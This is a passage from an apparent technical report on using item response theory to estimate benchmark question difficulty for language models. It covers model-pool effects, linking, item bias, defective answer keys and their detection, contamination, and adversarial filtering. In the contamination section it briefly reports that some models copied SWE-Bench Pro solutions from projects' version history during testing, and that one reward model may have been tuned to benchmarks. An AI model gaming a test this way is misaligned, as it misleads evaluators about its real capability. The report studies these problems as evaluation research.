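The distribution of competencies matters too. Jiang and colleagues point out that the competencies of AI models may be skewed or clustered instead of forming a bell curve. In their simulations, such distributions and small pools could make the faster IRT methods unreliable.

A question's difficulty is hard to estimate precisely when the models' competencies fall into widely separated clusters. Suppose six models have a competency of −2, six have a competency of 2, and there are none in between. All the strong models solve a question and all the weak ones fail it. The best Rasch estimate of its difficulty is 0, halfway between the clusters. But the same twelve answers would still be about half as probable if the difficulty were 1, which is only weak evidence against that value. Models with competencies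 near 0 or 1 would be needed to tell the two difficulties apart.

For some models, evaluators can see the probability assigned to each option of a multiple-choice question, which is more informative than whether the model picked the right one. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with these probabilities to 100 models with only right-or-wrong answers improved the question estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with only right-or-wrong answers. But many proprietary models don't provide these probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering may not have a single probability for each option. The simulations also assumed that both kinds of data measure the same thing.

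### Equal accuracy, different failures

Even when the models have a good spread of accuracy, the difficulties still depend partly on which models are chosen. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that pairs of models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Among models with over 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%.

Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing here, although both answers appear as 0 in the response matrix. If two models each score 70% and disagree on 38% of the questions, at least 16% of the questions were solved by only one of them. If they each score 62%, they could disagree on 38% and still have identical rows in the matrix. The 66% must come from weaker models, which get far more questions wrong and so have more chances to give different wrong answers.

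Yang and Wang conclude that the differences are systematic because the prompts were fixed and the models always chose their most likely answer. Those conditions make the answers repeatable, but they don't show that each difference reflects a lasting strength or weakness, since a model that barely prefers one option might switch if the prompt were worded differently. Either way, the difficulty estimates depend on which models are in the pool. In a pool of 12, replacing one model with another of equal accuracy changes the failure rate by about 8 percentage points on every question that only one of the two solves.

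### Twelve models and 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks in seven fields, including mathematics, coding and medicine. For the benchmarks that don't involve agents, they used 12 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. To choose them, they divided a public leaderboard into intervals, picked a model from each, and added a few from the top and bottom. They gave each model up to 32 attempts per question. For agent tasks, which usually require strong proprietary models, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models.

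They fitted the Rasch model, adding a term for guessing on multiple-choice questions. Every benchmark passed seven checks on the data and the fit. They also tested how the difficulties changed when they left out one model at a time, and concluded that 12 models were enough for stable estimates. But each of these tests kept the other 11 models, so they provide little evidence of how the difficulties would change with 12 different models.

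The study then rescales the difficulties so that each benchmark's easiest question is at 0 and its hardest at 1, and calculates two statistics. The first is the average distance the questions would have to move to be evenly spread. It was 0.10 or more for ten benchmarks, and the highest was ScienceQA at 0.178. The second is the widest gap in difficulty between neighbouring questions, which matters because a model could improve within that gap without raising its score. Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10, including HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions.

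Both statistics require more than a ranking of the questions. They assume that a step from 0.2 to 0.3 is as large as a step from 0.8 to 0.9. Consider five questions, with difficulty expressed either on the Rasch scale or as the chance that a model with a competency of 0 fails:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Widest gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch difficulty | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.33, at both ends |
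| Chance of failure | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% | 0.26, in the middle |

The questions fall in the same order on both scales, but they have large gaps between them on one and are almost evenly spaced on the other. A good argument for the Rasch scale is that, if the Rasch model fits, each extra unit of difficulty divides every tested model's odds of success by the same number. This makes the units equal in one useful sense, but it doesn't show that an even spread of Rasch difficulties is the right mix for a test.

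Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread of difficulties is the only neutral target when an evaluator doesn't know where two models differ. But the spread is even only on the chosen scale, and applying the same theorem to chances of failure would give a different mix of questions. They call the even spread a default, and say that an evaluator who knows which difficulties matter should use those instead.

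Rescaling also makes the results depend on the two most extreme questions, whose difficulties are often the hardest to estimate. If all 12 models solve a question on every attempt, its estimated difficulty based on the answers alone would be minus infinity. The fit gives it a finite value only because it starts from an assumed distribution of difficulties. If Q1 in the example moved from −3 to −4, the gap between Q4 and Q5 would shrink from 0.33 to 0.29, although neither question had changed.

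### Leaving out the model being scored

To keep each model's answers from affecting the difficulties used to score it, an evaluator can estimate those difficulties from the other models' responses. Leaving a model out changes a question's failure rate by at most one divided by the total number of models, which is about 3 percentage points with 30 models and 8 with 12.

The extra computing time is manageable. Based on the running times Zhang and colleagues report, repeating EIP 30 times would take under two seconds on an ordinary processor. Thirty Rasch fits would take about 15 hours on the same processor but under three minutes on a recent graphics processor.

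A bigger drawback is that each model gets its own set of difficulties, so two close scores may differ partly because the evaluator weighted the questions differently. The evaluator can avoid this for a particular pair by leaving out both models when estimating difficulty. Another drawback is that a fine-tuned copy left in the pool will repeat most of the removed model's mistakes, so the evaluator should remove the whole model family.

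### Calibrating on a separate pool

Estimating difficulty from a separate pool of models puts every scored model on the same scale. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* divided its models into a calibration group and a held-out group. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the calibration models alone and used those estimates to choose questions for a short test. They then used only the calibration models to fit a curve that predicts a model's full score from its short-test score and estimated competency. They measured the accuracy of these predictions on the held-out models.

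Estimating question difficulty with one group of models and scoring a separate group removes one kind of circularity, since a scored model can't make a question look harder by failing it. But the difficulty estimates still depend on which models were used for calibration. The evaluator also has to set aside models for calibration. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* had 192 models to divide between the two groups, many more than most studies have.

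A calibrated test also goes out of date. How much a question reveals about a model's competency depends on its discrimination $a$ and the model's chance of success $P$:

$$\text{information} = a^2 P(1-P)$$

With a discrimination of 1, a question whose difficulty equals the model's competency provides 0.25 units of information. If the model's competency is two units above the question's difficulty, the question provides 0.105 units, and at four units above, only 0.018. An evaluator would need about 14 questions that easy to learn as much as from one well-matched question. Adaptive tests postpone the problem by giving stronger models harder questions, until the calibrated set runs out of hard ones. Questions that every model in the calibration pool failed can't replace calibrated ones, because their estimated difficulties are mostly guesswork.

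### Resampling families and reporting uncertainty

To find out how much the results depend on particular families, an evaluator can use a family bootstrap:

1. Group the models by the base model from which they descend.
2. Draw as many families as there are in the pool, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Recalculate all the difficulties and competencies with every model from the drawn families.
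4. Repeat this about a thousand times and report the range that contains 95% of the results for each question.

Resampling whole model families gives wider and more realistic ranges than resampling individual models, because related models are included or left out together. To get a range for one model's competency, the evaluator can use only the draws that include its family, or keep that model fixed and resample only the others.

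The method needs many model families, but the 30 models in the EIP study come from only eight developers. If we treated each developer as one family, about a third of the draws would leave out Qwen, and the results might vary greatly depending on whether it was included. Seeing that variation would be useful, but eight families are too few to give precise ranges. Standard formulas don't avoid the problem. Takayama and Shimizu calculate standard errors that allow for dependence among one model's answers, but they warn that related models still violate the assumptions.

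Even a rough range for a question's failure rate helps readers avoid overinterpreting small differences. If 9 of 12 models fail a question, its failure rate is 75%, but a standard 95% interval runs from 47% to 91%. That interval treats the 12 models as independent draws from a larger population of models, which is optimistic. Model rankings need the same caution. Paquin and Jain found seven pairs of duplicate models whose overall accuracies differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, yet the two models in a pair ranked up to 11 places apart on MMLU. They therefore regard shifts of less than about ten places as ordinary noise.

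### Linking one pool to another

Evaluators often want to compare question difficulties estimated from two pools of models, such as last year's and this year's. If each analysis sets its own pool's average competency to zero, the difficulties aren't comparable, because this year's average model is stronger. The usual solution is to give both pools some of the same questions, called anchors.

For the Rasch model, linking only requires shifting one scale by a constant. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.4 in last year's analysis and −0.7 in this year's. The questions haven't changed, so the difference of 1.1 must come from the change of scale. Adding 1.1 to all of this year's difficulties and competencies puts them on last year's scale. With the 2PL model, the evaluator also has to match the units, for instance by comparing the spread of the anchor difficulties in the two analyses.

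More anchors make the link more precise. If the change in difficulty varies between anchors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the shift has a standard error of 0.1 with 25 anchors. The standard error grows when evaluators link several generations in a chain, reaching about 0.17 after three links. Every new pool has to answer the anchors. Evaluators also have to keep the anchors secret, because a leaked anchor will seem easier when new models take the test, which distorts the whole scale.

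Shared models can link two sets of questions in the same way. Sun and colleagues used this method when they wrote new questions to fill gaps in benchmarks. They kept their models' competencies fixed, gave the models each new question, and estimated only its difficulty. This avoids re-estimating the competencies, but any error in them carries over to the difficulty estimates for the new questions.

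The Epoch Capabilities Index extends the idea to whole benchmarks, using models with scores on several benchmarks to connect them. Epoch AI estimates everything together instead of fixing an old scale and adding to it, so later results can correct earlier estimates, but this also causes the small shifts in published values mentioned earlier. If very few models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, the comparison between the two benchmarks depends heavily on those models.

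Linking assumes that the shared questions or models behave the same way in both datasets. Takayama and Shimizu checked this for 22 models that appeared on both the Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM. Both leaderboards used MMLU, but the same models tended to get higher competencies from the HELM data. Much of the difference came from the scoring, because HELM recorded only whether an answer was right, while the Open LLM Leaderboard data contained the probability of the right answer. A model that gives the right option a 60% chance gets full credit in the HELM data and 0.6 in the other. After the researchers converted the probabilities to right-or-wrong answers, the average accuracies were much closer. The remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects, so no single correction could have removed them.

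The simulation by Kang couldn't reveal such a problem, because each simulated test had the same difficulty for every system.

### When a question is harder for one family

In human testing, a question shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A history question might favour students from one country over equally able students from another. With language models, the groups can be model families. The comparison has to be between models of equal competency, since one family may have a lower success rate on a question only because it is weaker overall.

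Paquin and Jain checked MMLU for this with the standard Mantel-Haenszel test. They sorted the models into ten bands of competency. For each question, they compared two families' odds of success within each band and combined the results across bands. The test classes the difference on each question as negligible (A), moderate (B) or large (C). By the usual convention, class B starts where one group's odds are about 1.5 times the other's. When they compared other families with Llama, 30.2% of the questions were in class B or C for Yi, 42.9% for Mixtral and 44.9% for Solar.

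These large shares suggest that a single difficulty per question often describes these families' behavior poorly. They probably overstate the number of lasting differences, because many members of a family are near-copies. If the original model happened to get a question wrong, models derived from it may repeat the mistake, and the statistical test counts each of them as separate evidence.

The test for unfair questions is also circular. To find out whether a question is unfair, the evaluator has to compare models of equal competency, but the evaluator estimates competency from the questions, some of which may be unfair. A set of anchor questions known to be fair would solve this, but the evaluator needs the test to identify them.

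Suppose two families answer three questions, and we measure how far the second family trails the first on each, in units of the Rasch scale:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed shortfall of the second family | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias against it if the families are equally competent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias against it if it is one unit less competent | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Both explanations fit perfectly. Either Q1 and Q2 are unfair to the second family, or they are fair and Q3 gives it an undeserved advantage. Collecting more answers would make the estimates of the shortfalls more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right, because adding the same amount to the competency gap and to every bias leaves all the predictions unchanged.

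The usual remedy, called purification, is to test all the questions for bias, remove the suspicious ones, recalculate competency from the rest, and test again. In the example, this would probably keep Q1 and Q2 because they agree with each other. Purification assumes that most questions are fair, or at least that their biases cancel out. If one model family had seen most of a benchmark during training, purification could keep the leaked questions and remove the clean ones.

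Paquin and Jain ran a second pass of this kind, using only the questions that had been in class A in all three comparisons, and again found more differences in science and mathematics than in other subjects. Only 4,714 of MMLU's 14,042 questions qualified, about a third. In a simulation with 1,000 to 4,000 test-takers, *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) found that reducing the anchors from 60 to 30 made the estimates of ability noisier. It also moved the detection rates further from those obtained with the true abilities, although most of the differences were below 0.04. A pool of a few dozen models would provide much less data for detecting unfair questions.

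To avoid this circularity, an evaluator needs a reason to trust the anchor questions that doesn't come from the response matrix. For example, questions written after all the models finished training can't have leaked into their training data, but they could still suit one model family's training better than another's.

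## Do models fail because the question is hard or because it is defective?

One question in GSM8K asks how many apples Marin and his neighbor Nancy eat in 30 days if they each eat four a day. The right answer is 240, but the answer key has 150, as if Nancy ate only one apple a day. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports the same error in a later multiple-choice version, where 240 isn't an option. A model that calculates correctly can match the key only by luck, so the question is scored as hard when difficulty is computed from failures.

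Other questions have no single right answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) quotes a GSM8K question that mentions ten stalls of cows in its first sentence and twenty stalls in its second. Grading can also go wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a grading program that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" on a question about the price of ice cream. In all these cases the response matrix gets a 0, the same entry as when a model can't solve the problem.

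### Why weighting by competency makes it worse

Wrong answer keys hurt strong models most, because strong models usually find the right answer. Suppose a strong model answers 95% of four-option questions correctly, a weak model answers 50% correctly, and both spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. If the key lists one of the wrong options as correct, the strong model matches it 1.7% of the time and the weak model 16.7% of the time, so the weak model is ten times as likely to get credit.

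If 5% of the keys are wrong, accuracy barely changes, but EIP scores change a great deal:

| | All keys right | 5% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a strong model | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a weak model | 50% | 48% |
| EIP score of a strong model | 100 | 100 |
| EIP score of a weak model | 58 | 92 |

About half of a strong model's failures now come from wrong answer keys, so about half of the competency it passes on goes to those questions. On average, their estimated difficulty is seven times that of the sound questions, compared with about three times when difficulty is measured by failure rate. EIP then divides their difficulty among the few models, most of them weak, that matched the wrong keys.

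The distortion is smaller when even the best models fail many sound questions. In the main study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o failed about a fifth of the questions, so if 5% of the questions had wrong answer keys, those questions would account for at most a quarter of its failures. That share grows as models improve.

One question is not enough to prove that this has happened. In the earlier three-model example, q3 came out hardest because only the strongest model failed it, and a wrong key would produce the same pattern. Still, the pattern is suspicious. In the 2PL model it is called negative discrimination, which means that success becomes less likely as competency rises. If the analyst allows negative discrimination, a wrongly keyed question will tend to have it. If the analyst requires discrimination to be positive, the fit will push it towards zero. The question then has little effect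 on the estimated competencies, although it still gets a difficulty score.

### How many failures come from defects?

Vendrow and colleagues re-examined fifteen older benchmarks that many researchers considered saturated, meaning that models scored so well that their remaining errors seemed to come from label noise (wrong answer keys and badly written questions). They tested several leading models on up to 600 questions from each benchmark and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 and corrected one.

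They could compare failures before and after the revision on 14 of the benchmarks. These are six of them:

| Benchmark | Average failures per model before | After | Share due to defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |
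| Navigate (following directions) | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0% |

On eight of the 14, at least three quarters of the failures came from defects. Navigate had no defects, probably because a program generated its questions and answers. Most failures on the Winograd questions were real mistakes by the models. One question described a pen used to stir coffee and said that "it" had "got full of ink". Several leading models of the time took "it" to mean the pen instead of the coffee.

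The count of defects is a lower bound, since the method misses a defective question whenever every model agrees with the key. The share of failures due to defects is less certain and could be too high or too low, because some failures on the removed questions may have been real mistakes. GSM8K questions with flawed reference answers also rank much harder than sound ones, as we would expect if model failures count as difficulty.

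Correcting a benchmark can change models' rankings as well as their scores. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before revision and second from the top afterwards.

Difficult benchmarks have more defects, perhaps because few people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of them without changes. They revised another 1,143 and left the remaining 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

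The most direct evidence about questions that a strong model always fails comes from physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, took four benchmarks and collected the 250 questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model. Physicists then checked each question in their own subfield:

| Cause of the failure | Questions | Share |
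|---|---|---|
| Defective question or wrong reference answer | 143 | 57% |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 | 38% |
| Real mistake by the model | 12 | 5% |

Measured by GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, all 250 questions had the maximum difficulty, but the model had actually failed to solve only 12 of them. On PHYBench, one of the four benchmarks, the grader compared the form of two expressions and gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal to it.

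These shares don't apply to failures in general, because a question that a very strong model fails every time is much more likely to be defective than one that half of the models fail. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on the physics part of HLE rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction, but this rise needs careful interpretation because the auditors excluded 86 of the 202 questions. Its rise from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter theory problems, is easier to interpret because the auditors repaired 29 questions and excluded only one.

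Programming benchmarks also contain defective tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents inspect 168 benchmarks, and the agents reported critical problems in over a quarter of the tasks. Auditors don't always agree on what is defective, though. For the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are defective, while *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% are impossible to solve as written.

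### Finding bad questions by their correlations

Reading every question in a large benchmark takes a lot of work, so several researchers have used the response matrix to decide which ones to read. Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average is a sufficient statistic for the model's competency, and the answers are otherwise independent, then the Rasch model must hold. Models that solve one question are then more competent on average, so they are more likely to solve any other question. No two questions should therefore be negatively correlated, except by chance.

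In the example with ten strong and ten weak models, the correlation between two sound questions is 0.25. The correlation between a sound question and a wrongly keyed one is −0.13, because the weak models do better than the strong ones on the wrongly keyed question. A question that correlates negatively with most of the others is worth checking for defects.

The researchers mainly use the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each right-or-wrong answer as the result of a hidden continuous quantity passing a threshold and estimates how strongly the hidden quantities for two questions are related. For each question, they average its correlations with all the others, then rank the questions from lowest average to highest.

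They applied this to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models, and asked experts to check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical benchmarks, for example, and a native speaker reviewed the Thai one. On the benchmark where the method was most precise, 42 of the 50 questions were defective, a precision of 84%. Vendrow and colleagues had marked 88 of the 997 GSM8K questions in this dataset as invalid, so a random sample of 50 would have contained about four. The expert also found 16 defective GSM8K questions that the earlier revision had missed.

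Some of the defects would be hard to spot without such a signal. In the Thai exam, scanning software had read the Thai numeral seven as a three, which removed the right answer from the options. A prompt in a safety benchmark used slang to request a negative stereotype of a South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that didn't understand the slang wrote harmless stories about birds and scored better than models that understood it.

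The method assumes that a single competency explains the answers. If a benchmark tests several skills, and models that are better at one tend to be worse at another, a sound question can correlate negatively with the rest. The method also needs a large and varied pool of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, which is at least twice the 30 in the main EIP study.

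### A ceiling for strong models

Land and Bikel use a four-parameter version of IRT:

$$P(\text{match}) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + \exp(-a(\text{competency} - b))}$$

Here $a$ is discrimination and $b$ is difficulty. The new terms are $c$, the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, and $d$, the chance that an extremely strong one does. $d$ should be close to 1 for a sound question, however hard it is, and close to 0 for one whose answer key is wrong.

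Estimating $d$ directly gives unstable results, so they fit a curve to each question twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0, and compare how well the two curves match the answers. In the example with strong and weak models, success on a wrongly keyed question falls from 16.7% to 1.7% as competency rises. The curve that tends to 1 can't fall, so its best fit is flat at about 9%, while the curve that tends to 0 can follow the drop. With 114 models, half strong and half weak, a typical set of answers would be about 80 times as probable under the falling curve as under the flat one.

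The real study used 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, most of which ask which of several responses is best. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' competencies from 16,300 questions that agreed reasonably well with the overall ranking, then held those estimates fixed so that wrong answer keys wouldn't distort them. Of the 200 questions the method ranked as most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key, excluding those with no clear best answer.

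Much simpler methods come close. Ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key gives 91.5%, so this disagreement provides most of the signal. The IRT method's advantage disappears in small pools of models. With only seven, it was correct on 71% of its top 100 questions, while simply counting disagreements was correct on 75%.

The method also missed many defects, despite its high precision. Of the 874 questions it flagged, 81% (about 700) had a wrong key or no clear best answer. The same was true of 3% of the more than 18,000 questions it didn't flag, or about 550.

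Neither detector can rank a question that every model fails, because the answers to it don't vary. EIP's convention gives such a question the highest possible difficulty. Land and Bikel read the 27 questions that all the general-purpose models failed. They judged that 22 had a wrong answer key and that the other five had no clear best answer, so none was a sound question that was too hard.

### A shared misconception looks like a wrong key

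These detectors are also circular, because they use the answer key to estimate which models are competent and then use those models to check the key. Which end of the scale counts as competent depends on most of the keyed answers being right. Even then, if strong models share a misconception, they will give the same wrong answer, and the correct keyed answer will look like an error.

This seems to have happened on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the 165 questions. The benchmark's makers had required two independent experts to answer each question correctly, so Land and Bikel assumed that the answer keys were right and the flags were false alarms. On these questions, weak models answered almost at random, while strong ones chose the same plausible wrong option. Some of the keys may be wrong, but the response matrix can't be used to tell, because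 adding more models with the same misconception would make even a correct key look worse.

The best reply is that a flag only selects a question for review, and the reviewer has evidence that isn't in the response matrix. One flagged question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curve with a given equation. The answer key gives 198.7 meters, but the integral works out to 209.1, which is also among the options, so a reviewer can tell that the key is wrong without looking at the models' answers. The error began in MMLU-Pro, which supplied a third of the questions in the main EIP study, and another benchmark then copied the error.

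The reply works only if the reviewer is independent of the models. Land and Bikel read all the most suspicious questions themselves, except those in GPQA, but their precision figures use labels from GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each key. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, though removing it hardly changed the ranking of questions. This rules out one form of circularity, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may still share misconceptions with the other strong models.

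AI reviewers also disagree with one another. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used models from three companies as judges to check a dataset of human preferences between pairs of responses. Any two judges agreed on only 60% to 68% of the pairs. One judge found 191 errors in the test set, but all three confirmed only 38.

Human experts are a better check, but not a perfect one, because experts also wrote many of the faulty keys. It helps if experts solve the question before seeing the key or the models' answers. Zhai and colleagues had two teams propose repairs independently and a third group of experts make the final decision, but they still left more than a quarter of HLE unsettled.

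Reviewers should also read some questions that no detector has flagged, without knowing which ones those are. An audit that starts from the questions models failed will mostly change failures into successes. It won't find questions where the models' answers match a wrong answer key, so the corrected scores may be too high.

### Counting only failures on valid questions

Instead of removing defects afterwards, an evaluator can build validity into the definition of difficulty. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* does this in a system called ATAD, which generates puzzles about text, such as finding the sentence that contradicts the rest of a passage. Its definition is

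$$\text{difficulty}(q) = P(\text{student fails } q \mid q \text{ is valid})$$

One AI agent, the "teacher", writes a question. A second, the "orchestrator", checks that it is clear, coherent and fair, and sends it back for revision if not. A third, the "student", then tries to solve it. If the student fails, the question goes into the benchmark. Otherwise, the teacher writes a harder version, which the orchestrator also checks.

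The researchers tested the value of this check by generating one set of questions with an orchestrator and another without. GPT-4o wrote both sets. Four models then took both tests and also reviewed the questions:

| Model | Accuracy, unchecked | Accuracy, checked | Approved, unchecked | Approved, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 72.4% | 38% | 87% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 65.0% | 72.9% | 56% | 90% |
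| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 65.7% | 72.4% | 66% | 88% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 65.0% | 71.9% | 99% | 100% |

All four models did worse on the unchecked questions, and three of the four also approved far fewer of them. The unchecked set looked harder at least partly because it contained more defective questions.

The table also shows that approval rates vary widely by reviewer. Gemini approved 99% of the unchecked questions and GPT-4o only 38%, so a check by Gemini would have removed almost nothing. GPT-4o rejected 13% of the checked questions as a reviewer, even though it was also the orchestrator for that set. "Valid" in the definition therefore means "approved by this orchestrator", and the difficulty scores depend on the choice of orchestrator as well as student.

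In most of the experiments, one model wrote the questions, validated them and answered them as the student. If that model has a misconception, it may write a question with a wrong key, approve it and answer it "correctly". The question will then look easy for that model and hard for any better model that gives the right answer. The researchers also tried using a different company's model in each role, and the models they tested scored about the same. This suggests that the overall difficulty doesn't depend on using one model throughout, but similar scores can't show that the keys are right. To check the keys, the validator needs evidence that the student lacks, such as a proof, a calculation or a human expert's solution.

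### Guessing and contamination

Defects make questions look harder than they are, but lucky guesses have the opposite effect. If every model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question picks one of its $k$ options at random, the share of models that don't know the answer is the failure rate divided by $1 - 1/k$. A failure rate of 60% then means that 80% of the models didn't know the answer if there were four options, 67% if there were ten, and 60% if they had to write the answer themselves. EIP pools these formats without a correction, so it understates the difficulty of questions with few options.

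Contamination, where a model has seen the questions or answers during training, has the same effect and is harder to correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives it as a reason for abandoning a coding benchmark the company had helped create. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, before its audit found the defects there. Models can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the software projects' version history.

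Defective questions can help expose contamination, because a model that works out the answer is unlikely to match a wrong answer key. Some SWE-Bench Pro tests require the exact name the original programmer gave a piece of code, even though the task doesn't mention the name. A model that passes such a test may well have memorized the original code.

Land and Bikel found a possible case among reward models, which score other models' responses. On preference questions their method had flagged, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but they can't test either explanation without the data. Such a model would score highly under EIP because it would be one of the few to solve questions that most strong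 models fail.

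## What happens when a benchmark keeps only the questions that models failed?

Benchmark makers often give candidate questions to one or more existing models, called filter models, and keep the questions that those models fail. This gives a crude estimate of difficulty from very few models, often with a single attempt by each, and errors in the estimate become part of the benchmark.

### Four benchmarks and their filters

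An early example is *SWAG* (2018), a test in which models choose the most likely next event in a described scene. A program wrote wrong endings and replaced those that a group of models could easily recognize as wrong. According to *HellaSwag* (2019), people scored 88% on SWAG, while the models of the time scored less than 60%. BERT, which Google released a few months after SWAG, scored 86%. Some of the same researchers then built HellaSwag with BERT as the filter. In each round, they trained a new classifier and replaced the wrong endings that it rejected easily. BERT got fewer than half of the finished questions right, while people got over 95%.

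Mirac Suzgun and colleagues built BIG-Bench Hard in 2022 by filtering whole tasks. From the more than 200 tasks in BIG-Bench, they kept 23 on which no model in the earlier published results had beaten the average human rater. Those models had answered without first writing out their reasoning. When Suzgun and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex write out its reasoning before answering, it beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks.

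MMLU-Pro (2024) used eight weak models as its filter, all of them small open-weight models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Yi families. It dropped every MMLU question that more than four of them answered correctly. It also added questions from other sources and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. HellaSwag and MMLU-Pro supplied most of the questions in the main EIP study, so model failure had already influenced which questions were in the response matrix before anyone computed a difficulty score from it.

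*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) screened questions with the strongest models available, which were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without an image. A question with a written answer passed only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed this screen and went to human reviewers.

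Some questions can pass such a filter by luck. If there is an 80% chance that at least one of the models solves a question, a contributor who submits it five times has a 67% chance of getting it through at least once.

### Two equally good models

Suppose model A has a 90% chance of success on each of 500 questions and a 10% chance on each of another 500. An evaluator runs A once and keeps the questions it fails, about 50 from the first group and 450 from the second. When A answers the kept questions again, it should solve 45 of the 50 and 45 of the 450, for a total of 90 out of 500, or 18%.

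The rise from 0% to 18% is regression to the mean. Some of A's failures in the first run were bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the second. A developer who made a trivial change to A between the runs could easily mistake the rise for progress. Phan and colleagues noticed that models still scored slightly above zero on their filtered questions, and attributed this to randomness in the models' answers and guessing on multiple-choice questions.

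Suppose model B also solves half of the 1,000 questions, but its strengths are unrelated to A's. Half of the kept questions suit B, so it scores 50%. The two models are equally good, yet B leads by 32 points because the evaluator selected the questions for A's weaknesses. A fine-tuned copy of A with the same strengths would also score 18%, even though it took no part in the filtering.

The Rasch comparison can't correct this because it cancels the difficulty of the questions but not the effect of selecting them. Across all 1,000 questions, A is the only solver as often as B is, so the estimated gap between them is zero. On the kept questions, A is the only solver 9% of the time and B 41% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.52 in B's favor.

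Running A more often before deciding what to keep has different effects depending on the rule:

| Rule for keeping a question | Questions kept | A's score when run again | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| A fails at least once in four runs | 672 | 30% | 50% |
| A fails a single run | 500 | 18% | 50% |
| A fails all four runs | 328 | 10% | 50% |

Requiring four failures removes nearly all the questions that A failed by bad luck. But it makes the comparison with B less fair, because nearly every question left tests a real weakness of A's.

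### Experiments on older models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of filtering model matters. They filtered four language datasets separately with each of 18 models, then scored all 18 on every filtered version. The filtering procedure, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions and removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right.

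Filtering with stronger models made the questions harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%.

The rankings also changed with the filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered questions may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the models may be close to guessing on them, so that small random differences reorder the list. Nearly all the MNLI scores fell between 35% and 45%, so chance probably explains much of the reordering.

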